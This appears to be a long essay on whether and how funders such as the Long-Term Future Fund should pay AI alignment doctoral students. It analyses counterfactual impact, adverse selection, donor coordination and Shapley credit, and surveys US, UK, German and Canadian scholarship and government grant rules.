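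The bridging grant does well partly because it leverages the university's money. GiveWell illustrates leverage with a charity that buys $5,000 worth of magic pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government could otherwise have saved 250 with its money, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. We have assumed that without the bridging grant, the university would have paid for the same student a year later. If it would instead have given her place to another safety student, we would also need to subtract that student's work.

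The recipient's comfort counts least in this calculation, apart from the extra hours of work that a top-up grant may buy. But top-ups can also affect people who haven't applied yet. Gleave pointed out that if students expect top-ups to be available, some who were put off by the financial sacrifice may decide to do a doctorate. He had in mind people later in their careers, who would take a large pay cut and may have children. I know of no attempt to count such people.

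### Who is left when other funders have chosen

A fund that looks for students with no other source of money, to avoid displacing other funders, risks choosing people whom others may have had a reason to reject. Good students can usually get money elsewhere, so the applicants who reach a fund like the LTFF are disproportionately people whom other funders have turned down. Gleave gave this adverse selection as a big reason for his reluctance to pay for doctorates.

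A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 students want to do a safety doctorate. Half are strong, with research worth 60 QARYs per $1 million, and half are weak, with research worth 10, so the average is 35. Other funders pay for 90% of the strong students and 30% of the weak ones. That leaves 5 strong students and 35 weak ones, with an average of only about 16. A fund that applied the average for all 100 students to these 40 would estimate their value at about twice what it is.

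How far the average falls depends on how well other funders pick the people an alignment funder wants. If they awarded scholarships at random, it would not fall at all. Universities look at grades, publications and references, which are good evidence of research ability but weak evidence of whether someone will work on a useful safety problem. An applicant whom a department rejected because her topic seemed odd may therefore be someone the LTFF should fund, while one rejected for poor references probably isn't.

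Gleave defended one exception, the $250,000 grant to Amon Elders. Elders had been ineligible for most scholarships, so not having one was little evidence against him, and his five offers counted in his favour. He had a master's degree with distinction from University College London and had worked for a year as a research assistant in Genoa. He planned to study how AI systems cope with conditions unlike those they were trained on. Gleave mainly worried that Elders might end up working on topics that would not matter in the long run.

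This is a good answer to adverse selection but only a partial one to displacement. Elders could have waited a year and applied for the few scholarships open to him. The grant was worth its full value if he had no chance of getting one, but only a fifth of that if he was certain to, because it would then have brought his doctorate forward by just a year. At even odds it was worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60% of its full value, assuming the scholarship would otherwise have gone to unrelated work. Gleave published no estimate of these odds.

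EA funders face adverse selection among themselves too. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023), an LTFF fund manager, described donors who told a colleague that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would, and they could do it faster. They thought, in effect, that d was close to 100% and that they were freeing the LTFF's money for its next-best grant. The colleague found that the LTFF had already rejected several of these projects and that others seemed unlikely to meet its bar. The true d was therefore close to zero, and the donations had freed almost no LTFF money.

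The reasons for such rejections are often private. Perhaps the most common reason on Linch's list was mediocre results from an earlier grant. Others included credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. But a rejection can also be a mistake. In one case, Linch was still checking some minor concerns about an applicant when another funder paid without, as far as he could tell, doing the same. None of the concerns turned out to be justified.

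A commenter from Manifund, a platform for funding projects, replied that a funder looking for rare successes shouldn't worry much about bad grants. If one project in a hundred is worth 1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing, then funding all of them gains 600. If two are worth 1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding all of them loses 1,000, and careful selection becomes essential. For student stipends, the first set of numbers seems closer to the truth, since a student who learns little in a summer does little harm. This supports taking chances on cheap grants, but it is a weaker argument for funding a $250,000 doctorate, because the same money could have paid for many smaller grants.

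### Should a fund offer scholarships to unfunded students?

Some people in the EA community have argued that these worries are overdone, and that a funder should openly offer up to three safety scholarships a year. Funders already paid for several narrower groups of early-career researchers, including independent researchers with little supervision. If those researchers are worth funding, they argued, doctoral students in safety should be too, since they are not much weaker on average, need less help and publish more respectable work. A student who brings her own money can also negotiate for a better supervisor and more freedom to choose her topic.

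To deal with adverse selection, they proposed funding only students admitted to a top-ten university. This would work well for people like Elders, who had the offers but not the money. Reading a hundred applications a year also seems like little work compared with the fifteen years of research that three five-year scholarships would fund.

Critics doubted the comparison because a large group can be much weaker than its best members, and they wanted evidence that this one wasn't. Supporters replied that they thought students at universities ranked between tenth and thirtieth were about as good as existing grantees. This doesn't fit well with the top-ten rule, which would exclude those students.

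Critics also said that good candidates rarely go without funding. They added that a grant gives students little freedom to choose their topic, particularly in the United States, because they still need a supervisor who cares about it. Supporters replied that students could choose supervisors who were already interested in safety. That would give students more freedom, but it also makes the grant more likely to replace other funding, since those supervisors may have their own grants for safety students.

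The supporters' best reply was that what matters is how much a scholarship achieves for a student with no other money, not how many students have other money. This is correct, and if students without other money are rare, the fund can make fewer awards. How many there are depends largely on eligibility rules, which differ a great deal between countries.

Funders can also give money to supervisors and let them choose the students. The LTFF did this with David Krueger's new group at Cambridge, because it thought he had every reason to recruit well and that it might be no better at judging his applicants. The grant was unlikely to replace other funders' money that year, because the university had made him an offer after many scholarship deadlines had passed. Gleave also guessed that students from a safety-focused lab would save the six months to a year that other graduates would spend reading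 the literature and forming their own views. At a 20% discount rate, this would make their later careers worth roughly 12% to 25% more. The argument for funding students instead is that a student with her own money can draw into safety research a professor who wouldn't have applied for a safety grant.

### When each funder waits for the other

While the manager is predicting whether another EA funder would pay, that funder may be making the same prediction about the LTFF. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, they can save their own money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

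*Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who share a favourite charity but disagree about the second best. Each gives to their own second choice, expecting the other to fund the favourite, which may then get nothing. Similarly, a student could lose a year while two funders who both like her application wait to see what the other does.

GiveWell thought that Alice and Bob should be honest and pay half each. It faced a more complicated version of this problem in 2014, when a donor told it in confidence of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted the charity to raise $6.3 million in total. If it recommended that other donors give $1 million less, the total would stay at $6.3 million and the donor's gift would add nothing. The charity would have raised about $7.3 million if the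 donor had kept the plan secret. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so that donors would not learn to hide their plans.

The LTFF's repayment agreement for Krueger's laboratory was another way to avoid waiting. The laboratory would have $200,000 whatever the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided. If that fund later gave $120,000, all of it would go to the LTFF, reducing the LTFF's share to $80,000. If it gave nothing, the LTFF would pay the full amount. Krueger could therefore make offers to students with short deadlines without waiting for a second decision.

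The weakness of this arrangement is that the second funder's first $120,000 adds nothing to the laboratory. That money is in effect a gift to the LTFF, so the second funder would agree only if it cared about the LTFF's other grants or about paying its share. A government would have no reason to agree. But a fund could put a similar condition in a student's grant, requiring her to apply for scholarships and return the fund's money if she gets one. In our example with d at 80%, the fund would then expect to spend only a fifth of the grant, and each $1 million spent would again produce 35 QARYs. The student would need to keep some of the money, or she would have little reason to try hard for the scholarship.

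Other funders have used simpler rules. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund paid a quarter of what the research organisation Rethink Priorities had asked for, because the manager guessed that a quarter was the fund's fair share given who else might pay. If every funder guesses too low, the organisation will not raise the full amount. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor to an AI safety research programme called his gift "not very counterfactual" because the programme was already well funded. He gave only the $25,000 minimum, to give others time to consider contributing.

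Hoffman, in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3*, criticized cost sharing, arguing that it makes sense only if one is very pessimistic about whether effective altruists can cooperate, and that nobody had seriously tested this. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* describes the opposing worry that if a large foundation promises to fill every gap, smaller donors may leave and spend their money on things they like better. It objects that there is no reason to act as though other donors will exploit you before they have done so. Universities could respond similarly. One more grant will not change a department's budget, but a department that sees EA funders pay for every safety student may stop offering those students scholarships, an effect the d for a single grant would not include.

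### Sharing out the credit

When two funders would each have paid for the same student, neither grant made a difference by itself, yet it seems odd to say that neither of them achieved anything. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposed to divide credit using a method from game theory. Imagine the funders joining one at a time, and note how much each adds when it joins. A funder's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. For two funders A and B, it is

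A's share = ½ × (value with A alone) + ½ × (value with both − value with B alone).

If either of them alone would have funded a student worth 35, and the one not needed spends its money on nothing useful, A's share is ½ × 35 + ½ × (35 − 35) = 17.5, and B's is the same. The shares always add up to the total, funders in the same position get the same credit, and no funder can gain credit by waiting to go last.

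Counting only what each funder changed can also lead a group of funders to a worse result. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. Each would count all 15 units for the joint project, because it can't happen without their gift, so both would prefer it to a separate project. But the two separate projects produce 20 units in total. With Shapley values, each donor counts 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

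But if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back, Alice should join him, because the total will be 15 if she does and only 10 if she funds her separate project. A donor who compared 7.5, her half of the joint project's value, with 10 would wrongly choose the separate project.

A fund choosing between students can make the same mistake. Suppose supporting one student is worth 35, and a university will certainly support her if the fund doesn't. If the fund does, the university will spend the money on unrelated work. Supporting a second student is worth 10, and he has no other funder. An equal split credits the fund with 17.5 for supporting the first student, so she looks like the better choice. But the total is 35 if the fund supports her and 45 if it supports the second student, because the university then supports the first. The displacement formula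 gives the right answer here, because it values the first grant at zero.

Defenders of Shapley values would say that the university's decision is fixed, so the university should count as part of the situation and not as one of the parties sharing credit. Sempere points out that when only one funder is left to decide, the Shapley value is the same as the counterfactual value. Defenders would add that most funders' decisions aren't fixed, since funders adjust to one another over the years. This is a fair defence, but it means that the manager must first work out which funders can still be persuaded, which is most of the difficulty. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes too far in calling the method "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation.

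The credit also depends on how many parties one counts. Sempere describes a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for half of those people, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000 people, at $2.20 each, although nothing about the programme has changed. A doctoral student may depend on a funder, an adviser, a department and whoever first persuaded her to work on safety, and there is no obvious rule for how many of them to count.

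## Can a doctoral student rely on university and government scholarships?

A student who gets into a strong American computer science department can usually count on a stipend and free tuition for her doctorate, but she may not be able to work on alignment, because the money often comes from a professor who needs help with something else. In Britain even the stipend is uncertain, especially for foreigners. The chance that another funder would pay for the same research therefore depends on the country she studies in and on her nationality, year of study and supervisor.

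### How universities pay for a doctorate

Most doctoral students in computer science in the United States earn their funding by working as research or teaching assistants. Professors with research grants hire research assistants, whose theses usually grow out of the work the grant pays for. Departments hire teaching assistants to run classes and mark assignments, often for a nominal 20 hours a week. Many students do both jobs at different times, depending on what their adviser can afford that year.

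A national fellowship gives a student her own funding. The best known is the Graduate Research Fellowship of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research in most sciences. In the current competition, the fellowship pays the student $37,000 a year and her university another $16,000 a year in place of tuition and fees (NSF, 2026). It lasts three years, so each fellowship costs $159,000.

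Students can spread the three years of funding over five, and most go back to being assistants in the other two. They may also work as assistants while they hold the fellowship, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's student guide, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*. After the first year, a fellow can take the money to another university, which makes it easier to leave an adviser who has no interest in safety.

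The number of NSF graduate fellowships has varied widely. In 2025 there were apparently 1,500 instead of an expected 2,300, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Eleven Notre Dame students, alumni awarded NSF Graduate Research Fellowships*. In April 2026 NSF (2026) announced 2,500 from nearly 14,000 applicants, a success rate of about 18%. It expects to award 1,500 in 2027, and if as many people apply, about 11% will succeed. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that the White House asked for deep cuts to the programme for both 2026 and 2027, then in July 2026 proposed expanding it.

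These totals cover every science that NSF supports. Alignment students may do better than average, because NSF says it will emphasise the administration's priorities, and artificial intelligence appears as a subfield under all ten of its major fields. Losing the competition rarely ends an American doctorate in computer science, since most students never hold the fellowship. Students who lose mainly give up the freedom to choose a topic. The cut would do more damage if departments had to pay for more of their students and therefore admitted fewer.

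Fewer British students can expect public money. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, supported 5,115 of the 29,445 people who began a doctorate in 2024–25, or 17%, down from 21% nine years earlier. The rest include students on university scholarships and students who pay for themselves.

Computer science mostly falls under one of UKRI's councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC supported 3,210 new doctoral students in 2015–16 but only 1,992 in 2024–25, a fall of 38%, although its spending on students rose from £182 million to £225 million. Part of the fall is temporary, because EPSRC pays for centres that recruit students in groups around a theme, and only 42 of its 65 new centres took students in 2024–25. The figures also leave out some AI students, whom UKRI counts under joint programmes. But UKRI aims only to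 keep its total intake at roughly the 2024–25 level, so a return to the numbers of 2015–16 looks unlikely.

UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 for 2026–27, and Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026) gives £23,805 for London. The Oxford student who got a top-up from the LTFF in 2021 had £15,000. Most of the increase since then has only kept up with inflation. UKRI calculates that a student on the minimum stipend in January 2026 was 6% better off in real terms than one in January 2021. It now sets the minimum to at least match the take-home pay of someone on the national living wage, the legal minimum for most adults. Gleave's argument for top-ups is therefore only a little weaker than it was.

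In Germany, a doctoral student in computer science is usually an employee. A professor hires her on a fixed-term contract and pays her on the public-sector salary scale, either from the group's state funding or from a project grant. She pays little or no tuition, and her nationality matters less than it would in Britain because she is filling a job. But a state-funded post normally includes teaching, and a student hired for a medical imaging project may have to do her alignment research in the evenings.

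### Who falls through

Government scholarships are particularly hard for foreign students to get in Britain. UKRI normally lets universities give up to 30% of the places in each intake to international students, and notes that competition within universities for these places is typically strong. Students can't apply to EPSRC themselves, so they need a university to give them one of its places. The University of Warwick promises at least 25 scholarships for 2026–27 across science, engineering and medicine (*EPSRC Doctoral Scholarships*). If there are exactly 25, at most seven can go to students who pay overseas fees.

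Winning a place may not be enough for an international student, because UKRI's *Guidance International Eligibility Implementation training grant holders* (2021) forbids universities to use UKRI money to cover the difference between home and international fees. The University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* lists a home fee of £5,238 for 2026–27 and overseas fees of £25,290 or £33,110. The difference is £20,052 or £27,872 a year, about as much as the stipend. Over three and a half years at these rates, it totals about £70,000 or £98,000.

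Universities deal with this gap in different ways. The University of Nottingham's *Doctoral Training Programmes* states that top-ups are available to international applicants, and the University of Bristol offers a small number of international studentships that pay tuition fees. At Imperial College London, one EPSRC scheme in the medical faculty has a single place for an overseas student, who must cover the difference herself.

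A private grant that covered the gap would bring in about £95,000 of UKRI money for her stipend and home fees. Because of the cap, the place would probably have gone to another international student without the grant, so the grant would change who gets the scholarship but not the number of scholarships. That need not matter to an alignment funder if the other student would have worked on something unrelated, but the funder should first check that the university wouldn't have paid for the gap itself.

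The American citizenship rule is stricter, since NSF fellowships are only for US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. It usually matters less, though, because departments and professors can hire students on visas as assistants. These students may have an income but little choice of topic.

Deadlines can delay funding for students of any nationality. Computer science applications for the NSF fellowship are due on 20 October 2026, for funding that starts in autumn 2027. Someone who decides in November 2026 to do a doctorate will have to wait for the next competition, which funds students from autumn 2028.

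The rules can also change at short notice. In September 2025, NSF stopped accepting applications from second-year students. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected in *NSF Makes Late Changes to GRFP Solicitation* (2025) that this punished students who had followed the common advice to wait a year before applying. Applicants in those sciences also had only 47 days to apply, although NSF's website promised at least 90.

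This exclusion matters for alignment because people often discover the field late. A student who begins a doctorate in computer vision in autumn 2025 and decides a year later to switch to alignment can't apply, because she is in her second year. Someone starting a doctorate after a master's degree is generally ineligible too, because NSF takes graduate students only in the first year of their first graduate degree.

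A few applicants meet the rules but still don't get their applications reviewed. Eos' *Graduate Students' NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being "Returned Without Review"*, from early 2026, found that NSF had sent back at least dozens of applications in fields on its own list of eligible subjects, and had told some students who appealed that the decision was final. The examples were in subjects such as neuroscience and ecology, so they are weak evidence about computer science. Students of AI governance have more reason to worry, since NSF won't pay for research expressly meant to bring about a particular policy.

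A gap in a doctoral student's funding can be short. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Toby Bonvoisin $18,000, or about $2,600 a month, to cover the seven unfunded months at the start of his Oxford doctorate. The fund manager, Asya Bergal, didn't think his plan to model the spread of viruses in hospitals was an especially good way to prevent a global biological catastrophe, but she thought that people early in a biosecurity career should put skills and credentials ahead of immediate results. She didn't know Bonvoisin, so she called him to ask about his motivations and plans, and then thought he would probably go on to work on long-term risks.

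The call gave her evidence about how valuable his career might be, but little about what the $18,000 would change. For a bridging grant like this one, a manager may learn more by asking when the scholarship starts, whether the university will hold the place, and whether the applicant can get a loan and would take it.

Other students, like Chad DeChant at Columbia, have a place on a doctoral program but no supervisor who can pay for their topic. Outsiders can't easily see this gap, because a department's records would list a student as funded whether or not he had been able to change topic.

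Master's students and undergraduates have fewer sources of funding. NSF supports master's degrees that include a thesis but not those that are mainly courses, and UKRI's stipend is for doctoral students. Most people who take a one-year taught master's in Britain therefore rely on loans, savings or their families. An undergraduate who wants to spend a summer on safety research has to find a university scheme or a professor with spare money. The sums are small, but these students rarely have the track record to win them.

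### What the student gives up

A student who takes public money often has to work on what interests her supervisor. Even if she has her own fellowship, a professor who thinks her idea is a waste of time can usually stop it without forbidding it.

A doctoral student also has to publish. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, argued that it is hard to get into a serious AI conference or journal without showing that something works or using theory to explain something already observed. Students and advisers who want publications will therefore prefer problems with current systems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. The commenter couldn't see how anyone would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans. They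 admitted having little data for this argument.

A doctoral student's thesis topic may also affect what she works on after the degree. Gleave thought it reasonable for a new student to imitate the people around her, because she will get the most detailed feedback on work like theirs. But she has to move on to important problems eventually, and he warned that this can be surprisingly difficult. Teams tend to hire people who have already worked on similar things, so a thesis unrelated to alignment is likely to lead to a job that is also unrelated.

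Teaching takes time that a grant could buy back. Suppose an American teaching assistant works 20 hours a week for 30 weeks, or 600 hours a year. If it costs as much to free her as NSF pays for a fellow, the price is

$53,000 ÷ 600 hours = $88 an hour.

This is just below Gleave's rough limit of $100 an hour for top-ups. If the university waived her tuition anyway, the grant would only need to replace her $37,000 stipend, which works out to $62 an hour. These prices are optimistic because many assistants work fewer hours than their contracts state, and some of the freed time will go to things other than research.

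Students can be short of equipment as well as time. When Gleave assessed David Krueger's new group at Cambridge in 2021, the laboratory it was joining had about two graphics processors per student, spread over many small machines. A student there told him that the shortage limited which experiments people could run. Students with little computing power may drop ideas before telling anyone about them, so their publications don't show the full effect of the shortage.

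### Is a doctorate a good way into alignment?

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue for the doctorate. This is mainly Gleave's opinion, and he limits it to people who want to become research leads, who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide what to do when the results arrive. He thinks someone who wants to become an excellent research engineer should join a good team instead.

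His main argument is that students learn to judge ideas faster with a mentor. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher may see at once that it won't work. A student who gets this advice every week could hear judgements on about 250 ideas in five years, whereas someone working alone might learn from ten finished projects. A mentor's prediction is less reliable than an experiment's result, but the student also hears the reasoning behind it. Over time she can learn to predict what several good researchers would think, and eventually to disagree with them.

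Gleave thinks that most people need at least an hour of mentorship every other week, and that an independent researcher who gets comments on a document every three months is unlikely to learn enough. He also values the security of three to five years of funding, which is enough time to try two or more ambitious research programmes. Researchers in companies often work on plans their managers have set, so they get less practice at choosing problems.

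One former doctoral student, who quit a German programme in technical AI safety, made a similar argument about feedback but reached the opposite conclusion. Doctoral students often work alone and see their supervisor perhaps once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on their topic. People in a company or non-profit usually talk to their manager more often and have a team to learn from. Both sides agree that frequent advice from a good mentor matters most, and they disagree mainly about how likely a student is to get it. The quality of a student's supervisor may therefore matter more than the choice between a university and a company. Gleave himself says a job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

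Critics say that most academic papers on AI safety never affect what companies do, partly because academics don't know which problems the companies face. A company researcher can also try a solution on the company's own models, while an academic who shows that a method works on a small model then needs someone with a much larger budget to try it at scale. This matters less for interpretability, benchmarks and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, which academics can often do cheaply, and for basic research, which nobody expects a company to adopt immediately.

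There is little evidence either way on how much the credential matters. Gleave points out that most research leads in industry seem to have doctorates, but this may only be because people who want to lead research tend to get one. Critics reply that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees, but two unusually successful people are weak evidence about an average applicant. Anyone who wants to be a professor clearly needs a doctorate, and it probably adds credibility in policy work.

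The strongest objection to a doctorate is the time it takes. A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes five years will finish in 2032. At the 20% discount rate that the CAIS modellers used, research that begins five years from now is worth about a third as much as research today. Gleave accepts that his advice looks poor if AI systems are likely to transform the world within five years, and much better if it takes ten. Doctoral students produce research while they study, so the five years aren't purely a delay, although some of the early work will probably be on other people's ideas.

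People often overlook one argument for the doctorate, which is that a student who takes a job at a safety organisation displaces another applicant who would also have done safety research. Suppose her research there would be worth 35 units and the next applicant's 30. By taking the job she adds only 5 units, plus whatever the other applicant does elsewhere. If she instead takes a university place from someone with no interest in safety, all of her safety research is extra. Doctoral work worth 10 units would then add more than the job, unless the other applicant did at least 5 units of safety research elsewhere. The argument depends on the organisation having a second applicant who is nearly as good.

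A doctorate can also be hard on students. Gleave calls the mental health of graduate students notoriously bad, although he suspects independent researchers may be no better off. The student who quit in Germany had planned from the start to reconsider after a while, and thinks more doctoral students should quit. A funder could offer a few months' living costs to someone who wants to leave a doctorate for safety work, which would cost far less than funding a new doctorate.

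### Can professors recognise good work on the core problems?

Some alignment researchers think universities have a more basic flaw than slow publication. They think the core problem in alignment is how to make a system much more capable than humans pursue the right goals, and that nobody yet has a good enough theory to say what progress on it would look like. Journals, conferences and professors judge work by the standards of existing fields. If none of those fields works on the core problem, academic approval shows only that the work meets some other standard.

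People who hold this view object even to some scholarships meant for safety research. One such fellowship asks applicants for a technical specification of their research and for an adviser who will confirm support. A critic objected that the point is to pay for research that nobody can yet specify, and that professors have an incentive to exaggerate their support for exploratory work when it brings in a funded student. The critic knew the work of about a dozen professors on the sponsor's list at least slightly, guessed that one or two of them would really welcome such a student, and asked for better data.

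This may be right about professors, but if there are no reliable standards for research on the core problem, a private grantmaker has no obvious way to tell a promising student from a confused one either. A private funder can at least use different judges. In 2021 four of six LTFF managers gave the highest possible score to John Wentworth's request for $35,000 to test his natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea he was pursuing outside any university. This shows that specialists can rank a project near the top of their list even when it has little chance of an ordinary scholarship. Their agreement doesn't prove that the idea was good, since people in a small community can share the same mistakes.

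Paying for time alone may not be enough. One grantmaker in the argument doubted that unconditional stipends of one to three years would help talented young researchers who had no mentor, no way to test their ideas and no access to advanced models. The case for a private grant is therefore strongest when a student has a capable mentor outside the university system and an idea that professors would reject because it is unfamiliar. A professor's objection is useful to the funder if it identifies a specific mistake in the idea, whatever the professor's field.

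### Saving the time of senior safety researchers

Universities can also train people while using little of the safety field's time and money. Effective altruists who have compared training inside and outside the EA community note that a degree or job outside it takes less time from the community's senior researchers, who would otherwise have to teach newcomers. It also saves grantmakers and employers some of the work of vetting people, and saves the cost of running special courses. Outside employers and funders are more likely to recognise the credentials, and the training may be better for some purposes.

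The saving could be large. An hour of mentorship every other week is about 25 hours a year, or 125 hours over five years. This is 0.0625 of a working year at 2,000 hours. With the CAIS weights of 10 for a professor and 0.1 for a doctoral student, and before adjusting for anything else,

cost of the mentor's time = 0.0625 × 10 = 0.63 scientist-years

value of the student's work = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 scientist-years.

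On these figures, a senior safety researcher would give up more than the student produced during the doctorate. This comparison can't be quite right, because part of a professor's value comes from the students they train, and it leaves out the student's later career. But if a professor outside the safety field can teach the student general research skills, the field gains a trained researcher and avoids most of this loss.

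The comparison also found disadvantages. Outside training may not teach what a safety researcher most needs, and doing well in it may be poor evidence of fit for a safety job. Some EA employers would learn more from good safety research on a blog than from an unrelated thesis. A doctorate is a poor way to try out a career for a year or two, because a mostly finished doctorate is a much weaker credential than a complete one. People may also lose interest in safety during several years among colleagues who don't care about it.

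People making this comparison doubted that either kind of training was better on average, and thought it more useful to ask which suits a particular person and career. They suggested compiling a list of supervisors who work on important topics or would let students do so, which could help many students for less than the price of one doctorate. They also suggested paying people to work with good researchers at think tanks. Someone familiar with think tanks warned that reputable ones might refuse a person who arrived with a funder's instructions about what to write, because they don't want to seem bought by an outside interest. A funder who pays for a university student may face similar suspicion if it specifies her topic too closely.

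### Does academia already do much of the work?

Many academics do research that helps with AI safety without describing it that way. They study why systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, how to explain a model's decisions, and how to learn what people want from their behaviour. One estimate from 2020 tried to compare their contribution with that of researchers who have ties to EA. It first worked out what share of academic AI research is relevant to long-term safety:

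relevant share = (C × o + S) × l

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and o is the part of that research that also helps with the safety of current systems. S is the share of AI research directly about the safety of current systems, and l is the part of all short-term safety work that will still help with much more advanced AI.

Suppose that C is 90%, o is 5%, S is 2% and l is 10%. These values are only for illustration. The relevant share is then

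(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.0065, or 0.65%.

The 2020 estimate was that roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. This share of 90,000 would be equivalent to 585 people. The estimate also treated academic work as 80% less useful than work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 585 to 117. A review of safety research from 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them with EA ties. On these numbers, academia was contributing about as much as the whole EA-linked field.

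The result depends heavily on the discount. One reader thought that working on a relevant topic without caring about long-term risk might make the work 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been very surprised if the figure were 98%. With a 98% discount, the 585 academics count as about 12. Another reader guessed that EA-linked researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, and doubted that people trying to do something else would solve the core problems. The estimate is also a count of people, so it doesn't account for the quality of their work.

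The numbers are old, and academic interest in safety was already growing in 2023. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* reports that one academic at the University of Amsterdam was planning a course that would cover scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check), and that four others were starting to read about existential risk from AI. The post's author expected academia's share of safety research to rise as ordinary funders took an interest. One commenter proposed that EA funders should normally not fund projects that could get an academic grant, and should look for work that seems "uncool" by mainstream standards. Another suggested hiring someone to help academics apply to traditional funders first.

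Even if academia contributes a great deal in total, a particular student may get no money for her topic, but the size of that contribution is useful evidence about which topics a university would support. A student who wants to make image classifiers more reliable can probably find a professor who will pay her, so a private grant for the same work adds little. A grant is more likely to change what a student with an unusual theory of goals does, because she probably can't find such a professor, whether or not her theory is any good.

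The table lists the likely alternatives for students in different positions, leaving aside money that funders reserve for AI safety.

| Student | Likely non-EA source | Main obstacle | What a small private grant could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen starting a computer science doctorate | Adviser's grant, teaching post or NSF fellowship | Adviser's topic; fewer fellowships expected in 2027 | A term or year without teaching; computing |
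| Foreign student in the US | Adviser's grant or teaching post | No access to the NSF fellowship, so less choice of topic | Time to work on a safety project |
| Home student in the UK | UKRI or university studentship | Few places; low stipend | A top-up or computing |
| Foreign student in the UK | One of the places open to international students | Cap of about 30%; fee gap of £20,000 to £28,000 a year at Warwick | The fee gap, if the university won't pay it |
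| Doctoral employee in Germany | University post or project grant | Project or teaching duties | A research visit or a few months between contracts |
| Student with a late offer | Scholarship that starts later | Missed deadlines | Several months' costs, such as Bonvoisin's $18,000 |
| Student who changes topic during a doctorate | Teaching post or new adviser's grant | Too late for NSF; new adviser may have no money for the topic | Costs until the new adviser finds money, or for the final year |
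| Master's student | Loans and savings; NSF for some degrees with a thesis | Few stipends for taught degrees | Living costs during a safety thesis |
| Undergraduate | University summer scheme or a professor's grant | Little research record | A stipend for a term or summer |
| Student with an unconventional approach to the core problems | Possibly a teaching post | Professors may not support the topic | Living costs, if a good mentor is available |

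## Which governments, companies and other foundations pay specifically for alignment work?

In 2026 a professor can win several hundred thousand pounds from a government programme to work on alignment, and Anthropic may pay a good programmer with no publications to do research for four months. A student who needs $7,500 for one term can apply to very few of these programmes. Several funders, some with EA ties, also pool their money, so it can be difficult to tell who paid for what.

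### Government programmes

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. According to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The total of £27 million (roughly $36 million) is slightly more than the LTFF gave away in over 820 grants between 2017 and 2026.

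Many of the recipients are established academics. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to name a university, non-profit or company that will receive the money. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and can cover salaries. The guidance doesn't mention students, though a professor could presumably employ one. The Institute pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones, which suits universities better than individuals who need the money for living expenses.

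The UK AI Security Institute originally planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. The Institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 (the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*).

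Canada gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, for a programme on AI safety. CIFAR spent C$2.4 million of it on 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In February 2026, CIFAR added four projects as its part of the Alignment Project. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Academics at the universities of Toronto and Alberta lead all four.

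Some Canadian grants can pay students, but only if a professor includes them. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years, which could be spent on students. The lead applicant needed a post at a Canadian university and expertise in the social sciences or humanities. That call closed in November 2025. A later call, for large research networks, closed in April 2026, according to Memorial University's *CIFAR* (2026).

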